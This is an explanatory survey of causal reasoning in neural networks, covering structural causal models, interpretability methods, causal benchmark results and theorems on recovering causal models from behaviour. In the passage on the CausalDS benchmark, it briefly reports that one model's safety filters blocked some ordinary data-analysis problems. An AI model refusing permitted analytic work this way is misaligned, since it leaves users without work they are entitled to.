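# Causal reasoning inside neural networks: definitions and internal evidence

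## Causal models and the inside of a neural network

Causal reasoning is reasoning about what makes things happen. It covers predicting the results of an action and judging how a past case would have gone if something had been different. Ordinary prediction only requires knowing which things tend to occur together. For example, a falling barometer can be used to predict a storm, even though pushing the needle down by hand would not cause one.

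A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit the training data. Nobody writes down the rules the trained network follows, so a correct answer to a causal question doesn't show how the network reached it. The network may have worked the answer out from causes and effects, or it may have learned the answer, or a pattern that happens to produce it, from its training text. Telling these apart requires a precise definition of a causal question and a way to observe and change the network's internal computations as it runs.

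### Structural causal models

Most machine-learning research on causality uses the structural causal model. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), explain it as a computer program for generating data. The program draws some random numbers, the noise, and then computes each variable in turn from the variables that directly cause it and from its own noise term. The formal definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) give in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* has four parts:

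- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model (the noise);
- variables V₁, …, Vₙ, whose values the model determines;
- one function for each of these, Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ are the direct causes, or parents, of Vᵢ;
- a probability distribution over U.

Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph. The usual theory assumes that the arrows never form a loop.

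Here is a model small enough to work through by hand:

1. Z := 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0.
2. X := Z with probability 0.8, otherwise 1 − Z.
3. Y := Z.

Z is a fair coin. X equals 1 with probability 0.8 if Z = 1 and with probability 0.2 if Z = 0. Y always equals Z. The graph is X ← Z → Y. Z is a common cause of X and Y, which have no arrow between them.

The sign := matters because an ordinary equation can be read in either direction. For example, y = βx + u, where x is a disease and y a symptom, can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, and then the symptom seems to produce the disease. Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, therefore treats each line as a one-way assignment. He also requires each function to stay the same when somebody changes another one. This second requirement lets the model predict the results of actions, which a summary of past data cannot do.

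### Association and intervention

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels in a short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*. Association is about what one observation indicates about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention is about what happens if somebody acts, such as a shop doubling its price. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened if the past had been different, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

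We start with the association between the gauge and the lamp. In 100 typical runs of the example program, the coin and the gauge both show 1 in 40 runs and both show 0 in another 40. The coin shows 1 and the gauge 0 in 10 runs, and the coin shows 0 and the gauge 1 in the last 10. The gauge therefore shows 1 in 50 runs, and the lamp is lit in 40 of those, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 40/50 = 0.8.

Forcing the gauge to 1 is written do(X=1). In the program, this means replacing line 2 with X := 1 and leaving everything else alone. The lamp still follows the coin and the coin is still fair, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5. Forcing the gauge to 1 has no effect on the lamp, even though seeing a 1 there without intervening is good evidence that the lamp is lit.

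Anyone who has the whole program can get this answer by editing it and running it. With only the data and the graph, a formula does the job. Pearl shows that if the graph has no loops and the noise terms are independent, it is enough to average over the direct causes of X. In the example the only direct cause is Z:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=z) · P(Z=z) = (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.5) = 0.5

This is the adjustment formula. In this example, it differs from the ordinary conditional probability only in how it weights the same two terms, 1 and 0. The conditional probability weights them by P(Z=z | X=1), which is 0.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails, because observing a gauge reading of 1 makes heads more likely. The adjustment formula uses the coin's unconditional probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5, because forcing the reading gives no information about the coin.

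The gap can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. But giving the drug to everybody would leave only 25% alive, and withholding it from everybody would leave 40%. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people with a symptom that appears only in those with a natural resistance to the disease, so the people who get the drug were likely to live anyway.

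The adjustment formula also depends on having the right graph, which the data cannot supply. Suppose that in another program X is a fair coin, Y copies X with probability 0.8, and Z copies Y. This program produces the same 40, 10, 10 and 40 runs, but forcing X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.8. Averaging over Z would still give 0.5, which is wrong here because Z is an effect of Y. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every structural causal model there is another that generates the same observations but gives different answers about interventions. So a network cannot get to 0.5 from the frequencies alone. It also needs information about which way the arrows run, whether from the prompt, its training text or a built-in assumption.

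A network does not need to contain a list of equations to have a causal model. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, count any model that distinguishes acting from observing as a causal model, and they name several formalisms besides structural causal models that do so. Structural causal models are the common choice because they define the right answers exactly, which gives researchers something definite to look for.

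### Counterfactuals in three steps

A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already been observed. Suppose Y := X + U, where U stands for unmeasured background conditions, and in this case X = 1 and Y = 3. The counterfactual question is what Y would have been in this case if X had been 0.

1. Infer the noise. Since 3 = 1 + U, U must be 2.
2. Change the variable. Set X to 0.
3. Recompute, keeping the inferred noise. Y = 0 + 2 = 2.

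These steps are called abduction, action and prediction. Answering an intervention question takes only the last two, with the noise distributed as it is in the whole population. Answering a counterfactual question starts with abduction, which uses the evidence to narrow the noise down to what is possible in this case.

When the evidence doesn't fully determine the noise, the answer to a counterfactual question is a probability. Hardt and Recht give the example of a driver who chooses between two routes. On half of all mornings, traffic is bad everywhere. Each route also has its own accident on half of all mornings, independently of everything else. Before the driver sets out, the probability that a given route is clear is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. One morning the driver takes route 1 and gets stuck. The cause could be bad traffic everywhere, an accident on route 1, or both, and these three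 possibilities are equally likely. Route 0 would have been clear only if the accident was the sole cause and route 0 had no accident of its own, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. This is lower than 1/4 because getting stuck is evidence that traffic was bad everywhere.

Inferring the noise means running the model backwards from results to conditions, and *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* identifies this as the step that takes the most computation. It also requires more knowledge than any experiment provides. Bareinboim and colleagues compare two models of a treatment that patients receive at random. In one, the treatment does nothing. In the other, it saves half the patients and kills the other half. In both models, a trial would find that half the patients survive, with or without the treatment. But a patient who received the treatment and died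 would have died without it in the first model and survived without it in the second.

The coin, gauge and lamp are enough to show that questions at each of the three levels can have different answers. The questions below all concern the lamp being lit and the gauge being at 0.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The gauge shows 0. How likely is it that the lamp is lit? | 0.2 |
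| Intervention | Somebody forces the gauge to 0. How likely is it that the lamp is lit? | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | The gauge showed 1 and the lamp was lit. How likely is it that the lamp would have been lit had somebody forced the gauge to 0? | 1 |

In the last row the lit lamp reveals that the coin came up heads, and forcing the gauge does not change the coin.

### What is inside a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to the other positions (in a language model, only the earlier ones) and brings in a weighted mixture of their information. The layer's other part, the feedforward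 block, processes each position separately.

Heads and feedforward blocks add their results to a position's vector rather than overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for studying networks from within, describes it as a passive channel through which the parts of the network pass information to one another. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

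A network's weights stay fixed after training. Its activations are the numbers its layers compute for a particular input, so they vary from prompt to prompt. Behavioural evidence comes from inputs and outputs alone, while internal evidence comes from reading or changing activations or weights.

Suppose a user describes the coin, the gauge and the lamp in a prompt and asks how likely the lamp is to be lit if somebody forces the gauge to 1. Any information that the model's answer of "0.5" depends on must pass through the activations between the prompt and the output. This information is usually hard to find because a single number in an activation vector, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept can be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often look for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

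### Probes, interchange interventions and circuits

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. To look for the coin, they would run the network on many prompts, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict Z from them. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain information about Z.

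A network's activations may contain information about a concept without the network using it. Mueller and colleagues point out that parts of a network often correlate with a concept that plays no role in producing the output, so probing yields many false positives. In the example, the gauge (X) agrees with the coin (Z) 80% of the time, so a probe that detects only X will still predict Z correctly 80% of the time. The lamp (Y) always agrees with the coin, so no set of runs from this program can distinguish a probe for Z from a probe for Y. Even a perfect probe for the coin might be detecting a trace of the prompt's wording that no later layer uses.

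To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it. In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, they run the network on one prompt and save an activation. They then run it on a second prompt, replace the corresponding activation with the saved one, and let the computation finish. Suppose the first prompt describes a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, and the second describes a fair coin. The right answers under do(X=1) are 0.7 and 0.5. If the swap moves the network's answer on the second prompt from 0.5 to 0.7, the activation carries something that the answer depends on. If the answer does not change, the activation probably does not matter here, though Mueller and colleagues report that other attention heads sometimes make up for a head that researchers have knocked out.

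Repeating such tests across the network can help researchers find a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that carries out a given task. An exhaustive search needs at least one run of the network for every component, and the number of possible groups of components grows far too quickly to test them all. Even when researchers know which heads matter for the task, they may still not know what algorithm those heads carry out. The formal theory of causal abstraction lets them test a proposed algorithm as a whole by comparing interventions on its variables with interventions on the network.

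### Causality in the network and causality behind the data

An interchange intervention is the do-operator applied to the network itself. It establishes a causal fact about the network, namely that a particular activation affects a particular output. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, call this within-model causality and distinguish it from behind-data causality, which lies in the process that produced the data.

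Every network has within-model causality, since its earlier steps determine its later ones, as they do in a pocket calculator. Whether a network also represents the causal structure behind its data is a separate question, because the causal relations inside it can easily differ from those in the system that produced the data. For example, a network that predicts the lamp (Y) from the gauge (X) needs an internal path from the token for X to its prediction of Y, or it could never output 0.8. The network needs this path even though X has no effect on Y in the system itself, so its internal connections can't simply be read as a map of causes in the world.

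Experiments can accidentally blur the distinction between causes and useful predictors. Mohammadpour and Franke criticise two earlier studies, by Rohekar and colleagues and by Nichani and colleagues, on this ground. By their account, each token in the training data depended only on the token a fixed number of places before it. Good prediction therefore requires an attention head to attend to that earlier token, and its attention pattern matches the true causal arrow because of how the researchers set up the data. The match is not evidence that the network distinguishes causes from useful predictors. In their own training data, Mohammadpour and Franke shuffle the tokens and sometimes hide the common cause, so that a token's position no longer reveals its causal role.

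The question is therefore whether a network represents behind-data causality and uses it to reach its answers. Suppose two hypothetical networks receive the prompt about the coin, the gauge and the lamp, and both answer 0.5. One, the lookup network, finds the matching entry in a stored table of prompts and answers. The other, the adjusting network, calculates the probability of each value of Z and the probability of Y given X and Z, then multiplies and adds according to the adjustment formula.

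More test questions will reveal that a network uses a small lookup table. If the coin's chance of heads rises to 0.7, a lookup network with no entry for that case will get it wrong. But a bigger table would cover that case and the next one. One successful interchange intervention doesn't rule out a lookup table either, because swapping the activation that selects the table entry would also change the lookup network's answer from 0.5 to 0.7.

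Researchers can tell the two networks apart by swapping the ingredients of the calculation one at a time. Suppose that in a second prompt the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and the lamp lights with probability 0.9 on heads and 0.4 on tails. The right answer is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If researchers carry over only the coin's probabilities into a run on the original prompt, and leave the lamp's behaviour as it was, the adjusting network should output 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is the right answer to neither prompt. The lookup network doesn't store the coin's probabilities separately, so swapping its activations can only exchange one stored answer for another.

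## What test scores show about causal reasoning

Most of the evidence on causal reasoning in language models is behavioural. Researchers give a model a benchmark, which is a set of questions with known answers, and count how many it gets right. A high score is good evidence that the model is useful for questions of that kind, but weaker evidence about how it reaches its answers, because there are often several ways to get a causal question right.

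### How causal benchmarks work

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a widely used benchmark, in 2023. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes it as about 10,000 problems on association, intervention and counterfactuals, each of which includes the causal graph and the necessary numbers. Clarke, Karn and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) that a program writes each question by picking a graph, some probabilities and one of ten question types, computing the right answer, and turning everything into English. Every answer is yes or no, so guessing scores about 50%.

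*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) includes a CLadder question about whether taking a drug increases the chance of freckles. Doctors assign the drug to some patients, but not everybody follows the assignment. In the unassigned group, 18% of patients take the drug and 30% have freckles. In the assigned group, 59% take the drug and 29% have freckles.

The right answer is no. Assignment raises the share of patients taking the drug by 41 percentage points and lowers the share with freckles by 1 point. If assignment affects freckles only through the drug, and the drug has the same effect on everyone, then the drug lowers the chance of freckles by 1/41, or about 2.4 percentage points.

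A model could answer "no" in easier ways. It could rely on general knowledge, since few texts describe drugs as a cause of freckles. It could also compare the first two percentages in the question, 30 and 29, and answer "no" because the second is lower. Yes/no scoring gives full marks for either method.

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests models on answers that are much harder to guess. The model receives tables of 0s and 1s from several "worlds" that differ in the variables the experimenter has forced to a value. It must then write a rule, such as "Y = not R", for every variable that has causes. A program runs these rules under the interventions the model has seen and under new ones, and checks the results. Rules that look different get the same credit if they behave the same way.

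The new interventions matter because a wrong rule can fit the original data. If a gauge and a lamp both copy a coin exactly, the rule "the lamp copies the gauge" fits every run until somebody sets the gauge to a value that differs from the coin's.

### The "causal parrots" charge

Language models learn from text, which is full of causal claims. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) makes the well-known criticism that a model can therefore repeat a causal fact without inferring it. Its main example is that altitude affects temperature. A scientist can discover this by collecting and analysing measurements, but a language model can pick it up from a Wikipedia article and repeat it when asked.

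This would also explain how models that learn only from observations can get any intervention questions right. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that observations alone cannot settle such questions. But a sentence stating that altitude lowers temperature is part of the observed data and contains the answer. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the theorem. A model that relies on such sentences should do well where its training text is correct and badly where the text is wrong or doesn't cover the question.

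They then concluded that language models "cannot be causal", which is a much stronger claim. Their explanation of the models' successes was a conjecture, and they tested it on models from 2023 or earlier. People can also reason with facts they learned from books. A student who has only read that altitude lowers temperature can still work out what a thermometer on a rising balloon will show. So it is more useful to ask whether models can do anything with causal facts besides repeating them.

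### Taking away familiar facts

If a model answers the freckles question from general knowledge, it should do worse when the words "drug" and "freckles" are removed. Yu and Zhou tested this by replacing meaningful names with placeholders such as X1 and X2. In CLadder, they replaced only the names of variables and kept the graph, the probabilities and the right answer. In CRASS and e-CARE, two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday causes and effects, they replaced every noun.

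The five smaller models in the main comparison were Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The nine larger ones were Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4 Scout, Llama-4 Maverick, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-Max, Hermes-3-405B, and DeepSeek-V3, V3.1 and V3.2. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

| Benchmark | Models | Original names | Placeholders | Drop in points (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
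| CLadder, intervention questions | Smaller | 61.8% | 54.2% | 8 |
| CLadder, intervention questions | Larger | 64.2% | 57.5% | 7 |
| CRASS | Smaller | 74.8% | 47.8% | 27 |
| CRASS | Larger | 91.6% | 62.0% | 30 |
| e-CARE | Smaller | 68.3% | 57.2% | 11 |
| e-CARE | Larger | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18 |

The smaller models' averages on CRASS and e-CARE leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer every time.

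The large drops on CRASS and e-CARE are hard to interpret. Answering these questions requires knowing what the nouns mean, because the questions don't come with a causal graph. Nobody, however good at causal reasoning, can tell what would have happened if a man had dropped an X1 on an X2. CLadder is the better test because its questions still contain the numbers needed for the answer after the nouns are replaced.

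On CLadder, the drop among the smaller models was largest for subjects on which people have strong causal beliefs, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points). This fits the idea that the models were using remembered facts. Yu and Zhou also point out that accuracy on association questions did not fall, and that placeholders made no difference on questions whose variables already had made-up names. But the smaller models were already at or near chance on both kinds of question, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

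Some of the replacements also damaged the questions. In the printed version of the freckles question, X3 first stands for freckles, but the last sentence is about the chance of X2, which had replaced "treatment". Another question became "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" Yu and Zhou acknowledge occasional bad grammar but argue that it cannot explain the overall pattern.

The bigger limitation is that these models had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing first. DeepSeek-R1, which does reason in writing, lost only about 3 points on CLadder but about 15 on each of the other two benchmarks. Clarke and colleagues report that OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, scored 94.1% on CLadder questions with nonsense names and 95.2% on questions that contradict common sense. These scores are about the same as on ordinary questions, so repeating familiar facts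 cannot explain them.

Remembered facts can also lead a model to wrong answers when a text contradicts them. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. They generated short stories from known causal graphs and asked the models whether one event in a story caused another. In one story, a stressful job led to a lack of sleep, which made a woman happier, so the job did lead to her happiness. GPT-4o did well when a story agreed with common knowledge and poorly when it didn't.

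The models also often mistook the event mentioned first for the cause when a story described effects before their causes. One such story said that a charity fundraiser was possible because of a wine tasting, which people had organised because of an art exhibition. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much.

Yet the models could often read these stories correctly. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the whole causal graph, then used a program to read the answer off it. This way, GPT-4o did about 50% better on the backwards stories, matching its performance on the forwards ones. The improvement disappeared when GPT-4o had to answer from the graph and the story itself. A wrong answer therefore does not show that a model failed to extract the right information. Measurements inside language models have also found signals that conflict with the answer.

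### Patterns in the questions themselves

Fresh questions with unfamiliar names protect against memorised facts, but the program that writes the questions can still introduce patterns that help predict the answers. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLadder questions, on which GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6-sol 93.5% with reasoning. They then trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, a few of its percentages and whether it contained words like "increase". The random forest scored 87% without access to the causal graph.

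It could do this because the generator's questions contain clues to their answers. Comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer many questions about the effect of an action, as in the freckles example. In questions about one kind of misleading correlation, the answer depends only on the wording. It is always no when the question is whether X affects Y, and always yes when the question is whether X does *not* affect Y.

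Language models can learn these clues too. Four open-weight models scored between 52% and 64% before Clarke and colleagues trained them on public CLadder questions. After 2,000 examples all four exceeded 80%, and after 16,000 they exceeded 94%. Copies of CLadder are widespread online, so companies may well have trained newer commercial models on some of them, though nobody outside the companies can check.

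Clarke and colleagues also removed parts of the questions. Deleting the background conditions and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. This small drop is weak evidence against causal reasoning, because a reader can often guess the graph from the rest of the question. Deleting probabilities that the calculation needs is a stricter test, because accuracy should then fall to 50%. It stayed 11 to 21 points above that, so the models must have been using other clues.

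The paper's preferred explanation is that the models learned surface patterns from CLadder data, but some evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. On CLadder's deterministic counterfactual questions, where the noise plays no part, the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.0%. On these questions, GPT-5.5 was therefore not relying on the clues that the random forest used.

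But GPT-5.5's skill did not carry over to CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. The model scored 50.3% even with reasoning switched on, and no other commercial model in the study scored above 52.2%. The random forest scored 79.1%, so CounterBench also has surface patterns, which the commercial models evidently didn't use.

### Learning and using a causal model

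Another way to prevent models from relying on old knowledge is to train them on an invented world. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, did this with worlds made of true/false variables and known causal rules. The researchers turned observations from each world into text, fine-tuned language models on the text (trained them a little further), and then asked them to make predictions and answer association and intervention questions.

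The models learned individual causal rules. They could also handle changes in how often different situations occurred, as long as the training text included some examples of the new mix. They struggled to combine rules into new chains, handle scenarios with a new structure, and apply what they had learned on one task to a related one. For example, a model might learn that a switch controls a pump and that the pump fills a tank, but fail to work out how the switch affects the tank. The study concludes that the models store local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the world.

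ReplaySCM instead provides all the evidence in the prompt. Here too, the models got many parts right but often failed to combine them correctly. GPT-5.4 did best overall. It wrote rules that worked in every old and new world on 34% of problems when the prompt revealed the causal order of the variables, and on 29% when the order was hidden. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 29% and 16%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26% and 12%. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 identified most of the direct causes, but only 28% of its answers gave the complete set correctly for every variable.

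The problems are hard partly because several sets of rules can fit the same data. Batzoglou therefore added worlds to rule out every alternative he could find. After that, any answer that fitted the old worlds also worked in the new ones, so the models failed only when they did not find rules that fitted the old ones. Problems with a hidden order were still harder. On the original problems, a conventional search program solved 60% of those with a known order and 54% of those with a hidden one, while GPT-5.4 solved 34% and 29%. The language models could not use tools, so they could not run such a search.

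Newer models do much better when they can write and run code. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve of them as data analysts. Each problem has an invented story and, usually, a table of data from a hidden structural causal model. The model being tested has to decide whether the story and the data can answer the question, then either estimate the answer or decline to give one. There are two exams, one that imitates the mix of problems in real datasets and one that is deliberately hard.

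All twelve models identified the causal graph from the story almost without error. On questions with a definite right answer, including whether to decline to answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on the realistic exam and 90.4% on the hard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% and 85.4%. Its safety filters blocked some of the realistic problems, which counted as failures. Leban and colleagues removed problems that triggered the filters before assembling the hard exam. The results stayed stable in a separate check that changed only the stories and variable names.

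The most common reasoning error was to claim that a question had an answer when the graph did not determine one. In one problem, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and an unmeasured soil property affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy plays the same role as the drug assignment in the freckles question. It can be used to calculate the average effect of irrigation only with a further assumption, such as irrigation having the same effect on every field. Even models that correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones, and their uncertainty ranges were too narrow.

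These results are hard to explain if the model only repeats causal facts from its training text. But they reveal little about what happens inside the network, because the model chooses the analysis and writes the code while ordinary statistical software does much of the calculation.

### What a perfect score would leave open

A system may make no mistakes and still have no model of its subject. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a program that predicts the state of a tic-tac-toe board by looking up the moves so far in a table. The table is easy to store because there are fewer than a million possible sequences of moves. The program is always right, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Their definition of a "world model" therefore depends on what is inside a network, and perfect accuracy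 is not enough to meet it.

A big enough lookup table could pass any finite test in the same way. The usual reply is that the table soon becomes implausibly large. Some CLadder questions contain seven probabilities. If each can be any whole percentage from 0 to 100, a single wording has about 107 trillion combinations. A model that looked up the answers it had stored and guessed the rest would need about 89% of these questions in its table to score 94.7% on a random sample of them. That is far more than a network with a few trillion weights could plausibly store one by one.

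Millière and Buckner accept a version of this reply in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. They treat memorisation as the null hypothesis, the explanation researchers should try to rule out first, because neural networks can memorise millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no rule to learn. But they argue that memorisation can't account for everything language models do.

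Ruling out a table still leaves many other possibilities. Comparing the first two percentages in a question requires no table, and it works on numbers the model has never seen. Harder questions can expose that shortcut, but even a model that answers every possible question correctly could be using any of several methods. In the example of the coin, the gauge and the lamp, it could apply the adjustment formula, or it could go through the possible runs of the edited program one by one and add up the probabilities of those in which the lamp is lit. Both methods give the same answer for every coin. Some theorems show how to infer a causal model from behaviour, but they assume good performance across a range of interventions, which a sample of test questions cannot establish.

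Millière and Buckner note that their case against memorisation did not identify the mechanism behind the models' successes. To find it, they argue, researchers have to intervene on the network's internal parts. They draw on a philosophical account on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. Biologists work this way when they remove a gene or stimulate part of a brain to see what changes. Researchers could list every mathematical operation in the network and still not know which ones matter for a particular answer.

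Probes alone cannot show that a network represents something. Millière and Buckner compare them to an instrument that works out, from the ripples on a pond, which word someone has thrown in as block letters, even though the pond does not represent the word. They set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something: the pattern must carry information about that thing, it must influence the network's behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and the network must be able to misrepresent the thing.

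When researchers use an interchange intervention to test for that influence, the size and direction of the change in the answer matter, because almost any large disturbance to a network can change the answer.

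## Theorems that infer a causal model from behaviour

Unlike a benchmark score, a theorem can assume that an agent acts well after every change of a certain kind. Recent theorems use this assumption to recover a causal model from the agent's choices. They are easier to understand after an older result, which shows how little we can infer about one kind of causal knowledge from another.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

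The gap between observations and interventions is one case of the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved for the three levels of observations, interventions and counterfactuals. For almost every structural causal model, some other model matches it on every question at one level but differs on a question at the next level up.

Two small programs illustrate this for association and intervention. In the first, X is a fair coin flip and Y := X. In the second, Y is a fair coin flip and X := Y. Both programs produce two 0s in half of all runs and two 1s in the other half, so observation alone can't distinguish them. But forcing X to 1 makes Y always 1 in the first program. In the second, it replaces the assignment X := Y and doesn't affect Y, which is still 1 only half the time.

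We can illustrate the step from intervention to counterfactuals by writing the two treatments that no trial could tell apart as programs. Let X and U be separate fair coins, and suppose nobody can observe or set U. The treatment that does nothing becomes Y := U. The one that saves half the patients and kills the other half becomes Y := X xor U, which is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they match. In both programs, Y is 1 half the time whatever value we set X to, and setting Y has no effect on X. But suppose one run gave X = 1 and Y = 1. In the first program, U must have been 1, so Y would still have been 1 if X had been 0. In the second, U must have been 0, so Y would have been 0.

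The examples prove that some models have such twins, and the theorem proves that almost every model does. "Almost every" means that somebody who picked a model's probabilities at random would have zero probability of picking an exception. For example, if a drug saves everybody who takes it and everybody who goes without it dies, a trial settles what would have happened to each patient, but this requires probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reached a similar conclusion using a different mathematical notion of size. They showed that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, which is the topological term for a negligible set.

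An assumption from outside the data, such as that X happened before Y, can help, but more computing power or more data of the same kind does not.

### Whether the limit applies to networks trained on text

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, used the hierarchy to argue that the machine learning of the time could not reason about causes. Training fits a system to a stream of data, but questions about interventions require information from the level of interventions or above. On this view, a system that only optimises some property of the data it has observed stays at the level of association, so it could not work out what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. Pearl argued that the choice of objective makes no difference, in response to defenders of deep learning who had said that their methods differ from ordinary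 curve fitting because they try to avoid overfitting.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, accept the hierarchy but reject this conclusion. They argue that the data a network receives passively can still describe interventions and their results. They quote a passage from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in which Alice eats a cake to find out whether it will make her larger or smaller, and then grows. They also tested the idea on a small transformer, and the results support it.

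Their reply undermines Pearl's argument. A text might contain many sentences like "Ann pushed the gauge to 1 and the lamp stayed dark." A network that learns to predict how these sentences end has learned something about P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) without intervening itself. This goes beyond the loophole that Zečević and colleagues described, in which the text states the causal fact.

But stories about actions are rarely controlled experiments. If Ann only pushes the gauge when the coin has come up tails, the lamp is dark in every sentence that reports a push, which suggests an answer of 0 when the right one is 0.5. Correcting for this requires some information about why Ann acts when she does. Reports of interventions also don't settle most counterfactuals, unless the text contains good counterfactual reasoning too. So Pearl's argument doesn't rule out that a network trained on text could go beyond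 association, but separate evidence is needed to show that any particular network has done so.

### Recovering a causal graph from decisions

Pearl also claimed that coping with a changed environment requires a causal model. The causal hierarchy theorem does not prove this, because it is about answering every causal question, and acting well might require answering only a few. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that an earlier result, Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, shows only that at least one optimal regulator acts as a fixed function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as doing the same thing in every state, so the theorem does not establish the claim it is famous for, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

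Richens and Everitt proved a result much closer to Pearl's claim. Their agent makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and on the state of the world. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment, and have to judge each patient's risk without first experimenting there. The theorem assumes the following:

- A causal graph describes the world. It includes all common causes, and each variable has a finite number of possible values.
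- The decision does not affect the parts of the world that the payoff depends on. A weather forecast meets this condition, but a robot moving boxes does not.
- No single way of deciding is best under every possible distribution of the world's variables.
- The agent knows what change somebody has made to the world.
- The agent decides well after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for instance by fixing it or flipping it. Hiding some of the agent's inputs also counts.

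Regret measures how well an agent decides. It is the average payoff the agent loses compared with the best possible policy, where a policy is a rule that turns the agent's observations into decisions.

If the regret is always zero, the agent's policies determine the complete causal graph of everything that affects the payoff, along with all the probabilities, for almost all such worlds. The exceptions are finely tuned worlds where, for example, a variable changes how much the payoff varies but never its average, so the best decision does not depend on it. Richens and Everitt also proved that, conversely, anyone with the causal model can work out the best policy after any of these changes, for any payoff that depends on the same variables.

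The proof recovers the model from the points where the agent's decision switches. In the example of the coin, the gauge and the lamp, suppose a bettor must guess whether the lamp is lit. Correctly guessing "lit" earns 3 points, correctly guessing "dark" earns 1, and a wrong guess earns nothing. The bettor can usually see the gauge, but researchers cover it for this test. They want to find p, the probability that the lamp is lit if somebody forces the gauge to 1.

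1. They tell the bettor that with probability q somebody will force the gauge to 1, and that otherwise somebody will force the lamp off. The lamp is then lit with probability qp.
2. Calling "lit" earns 3qp points on average, and calling "dark" earns 1 − qp. The two are equal when q = 1/(4p).
3. They raise q from 0 to 1, note where the bettor switches from "dark" to "lit", and solve for p.

A perfect bettor switches at q = 0.5, which gives p = 0.5. A bettor who confused forcing the gauge with seeing it would use p = 0.8 and switch at about q = 0.31. Repeating the test with other interventions reveals the arrows in the causal graph.

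| What somebody forces | Probability that the lamp is lit | Where a perfect bettor switches |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge to 1 | 0.5 | q = 0.5 |
| Gauge to 0 | 0.5 | q = 0.5 |
| Coin to heads | 1 | q = 0.25 |
| Coin to tails | 0 | Never (always "dark") |

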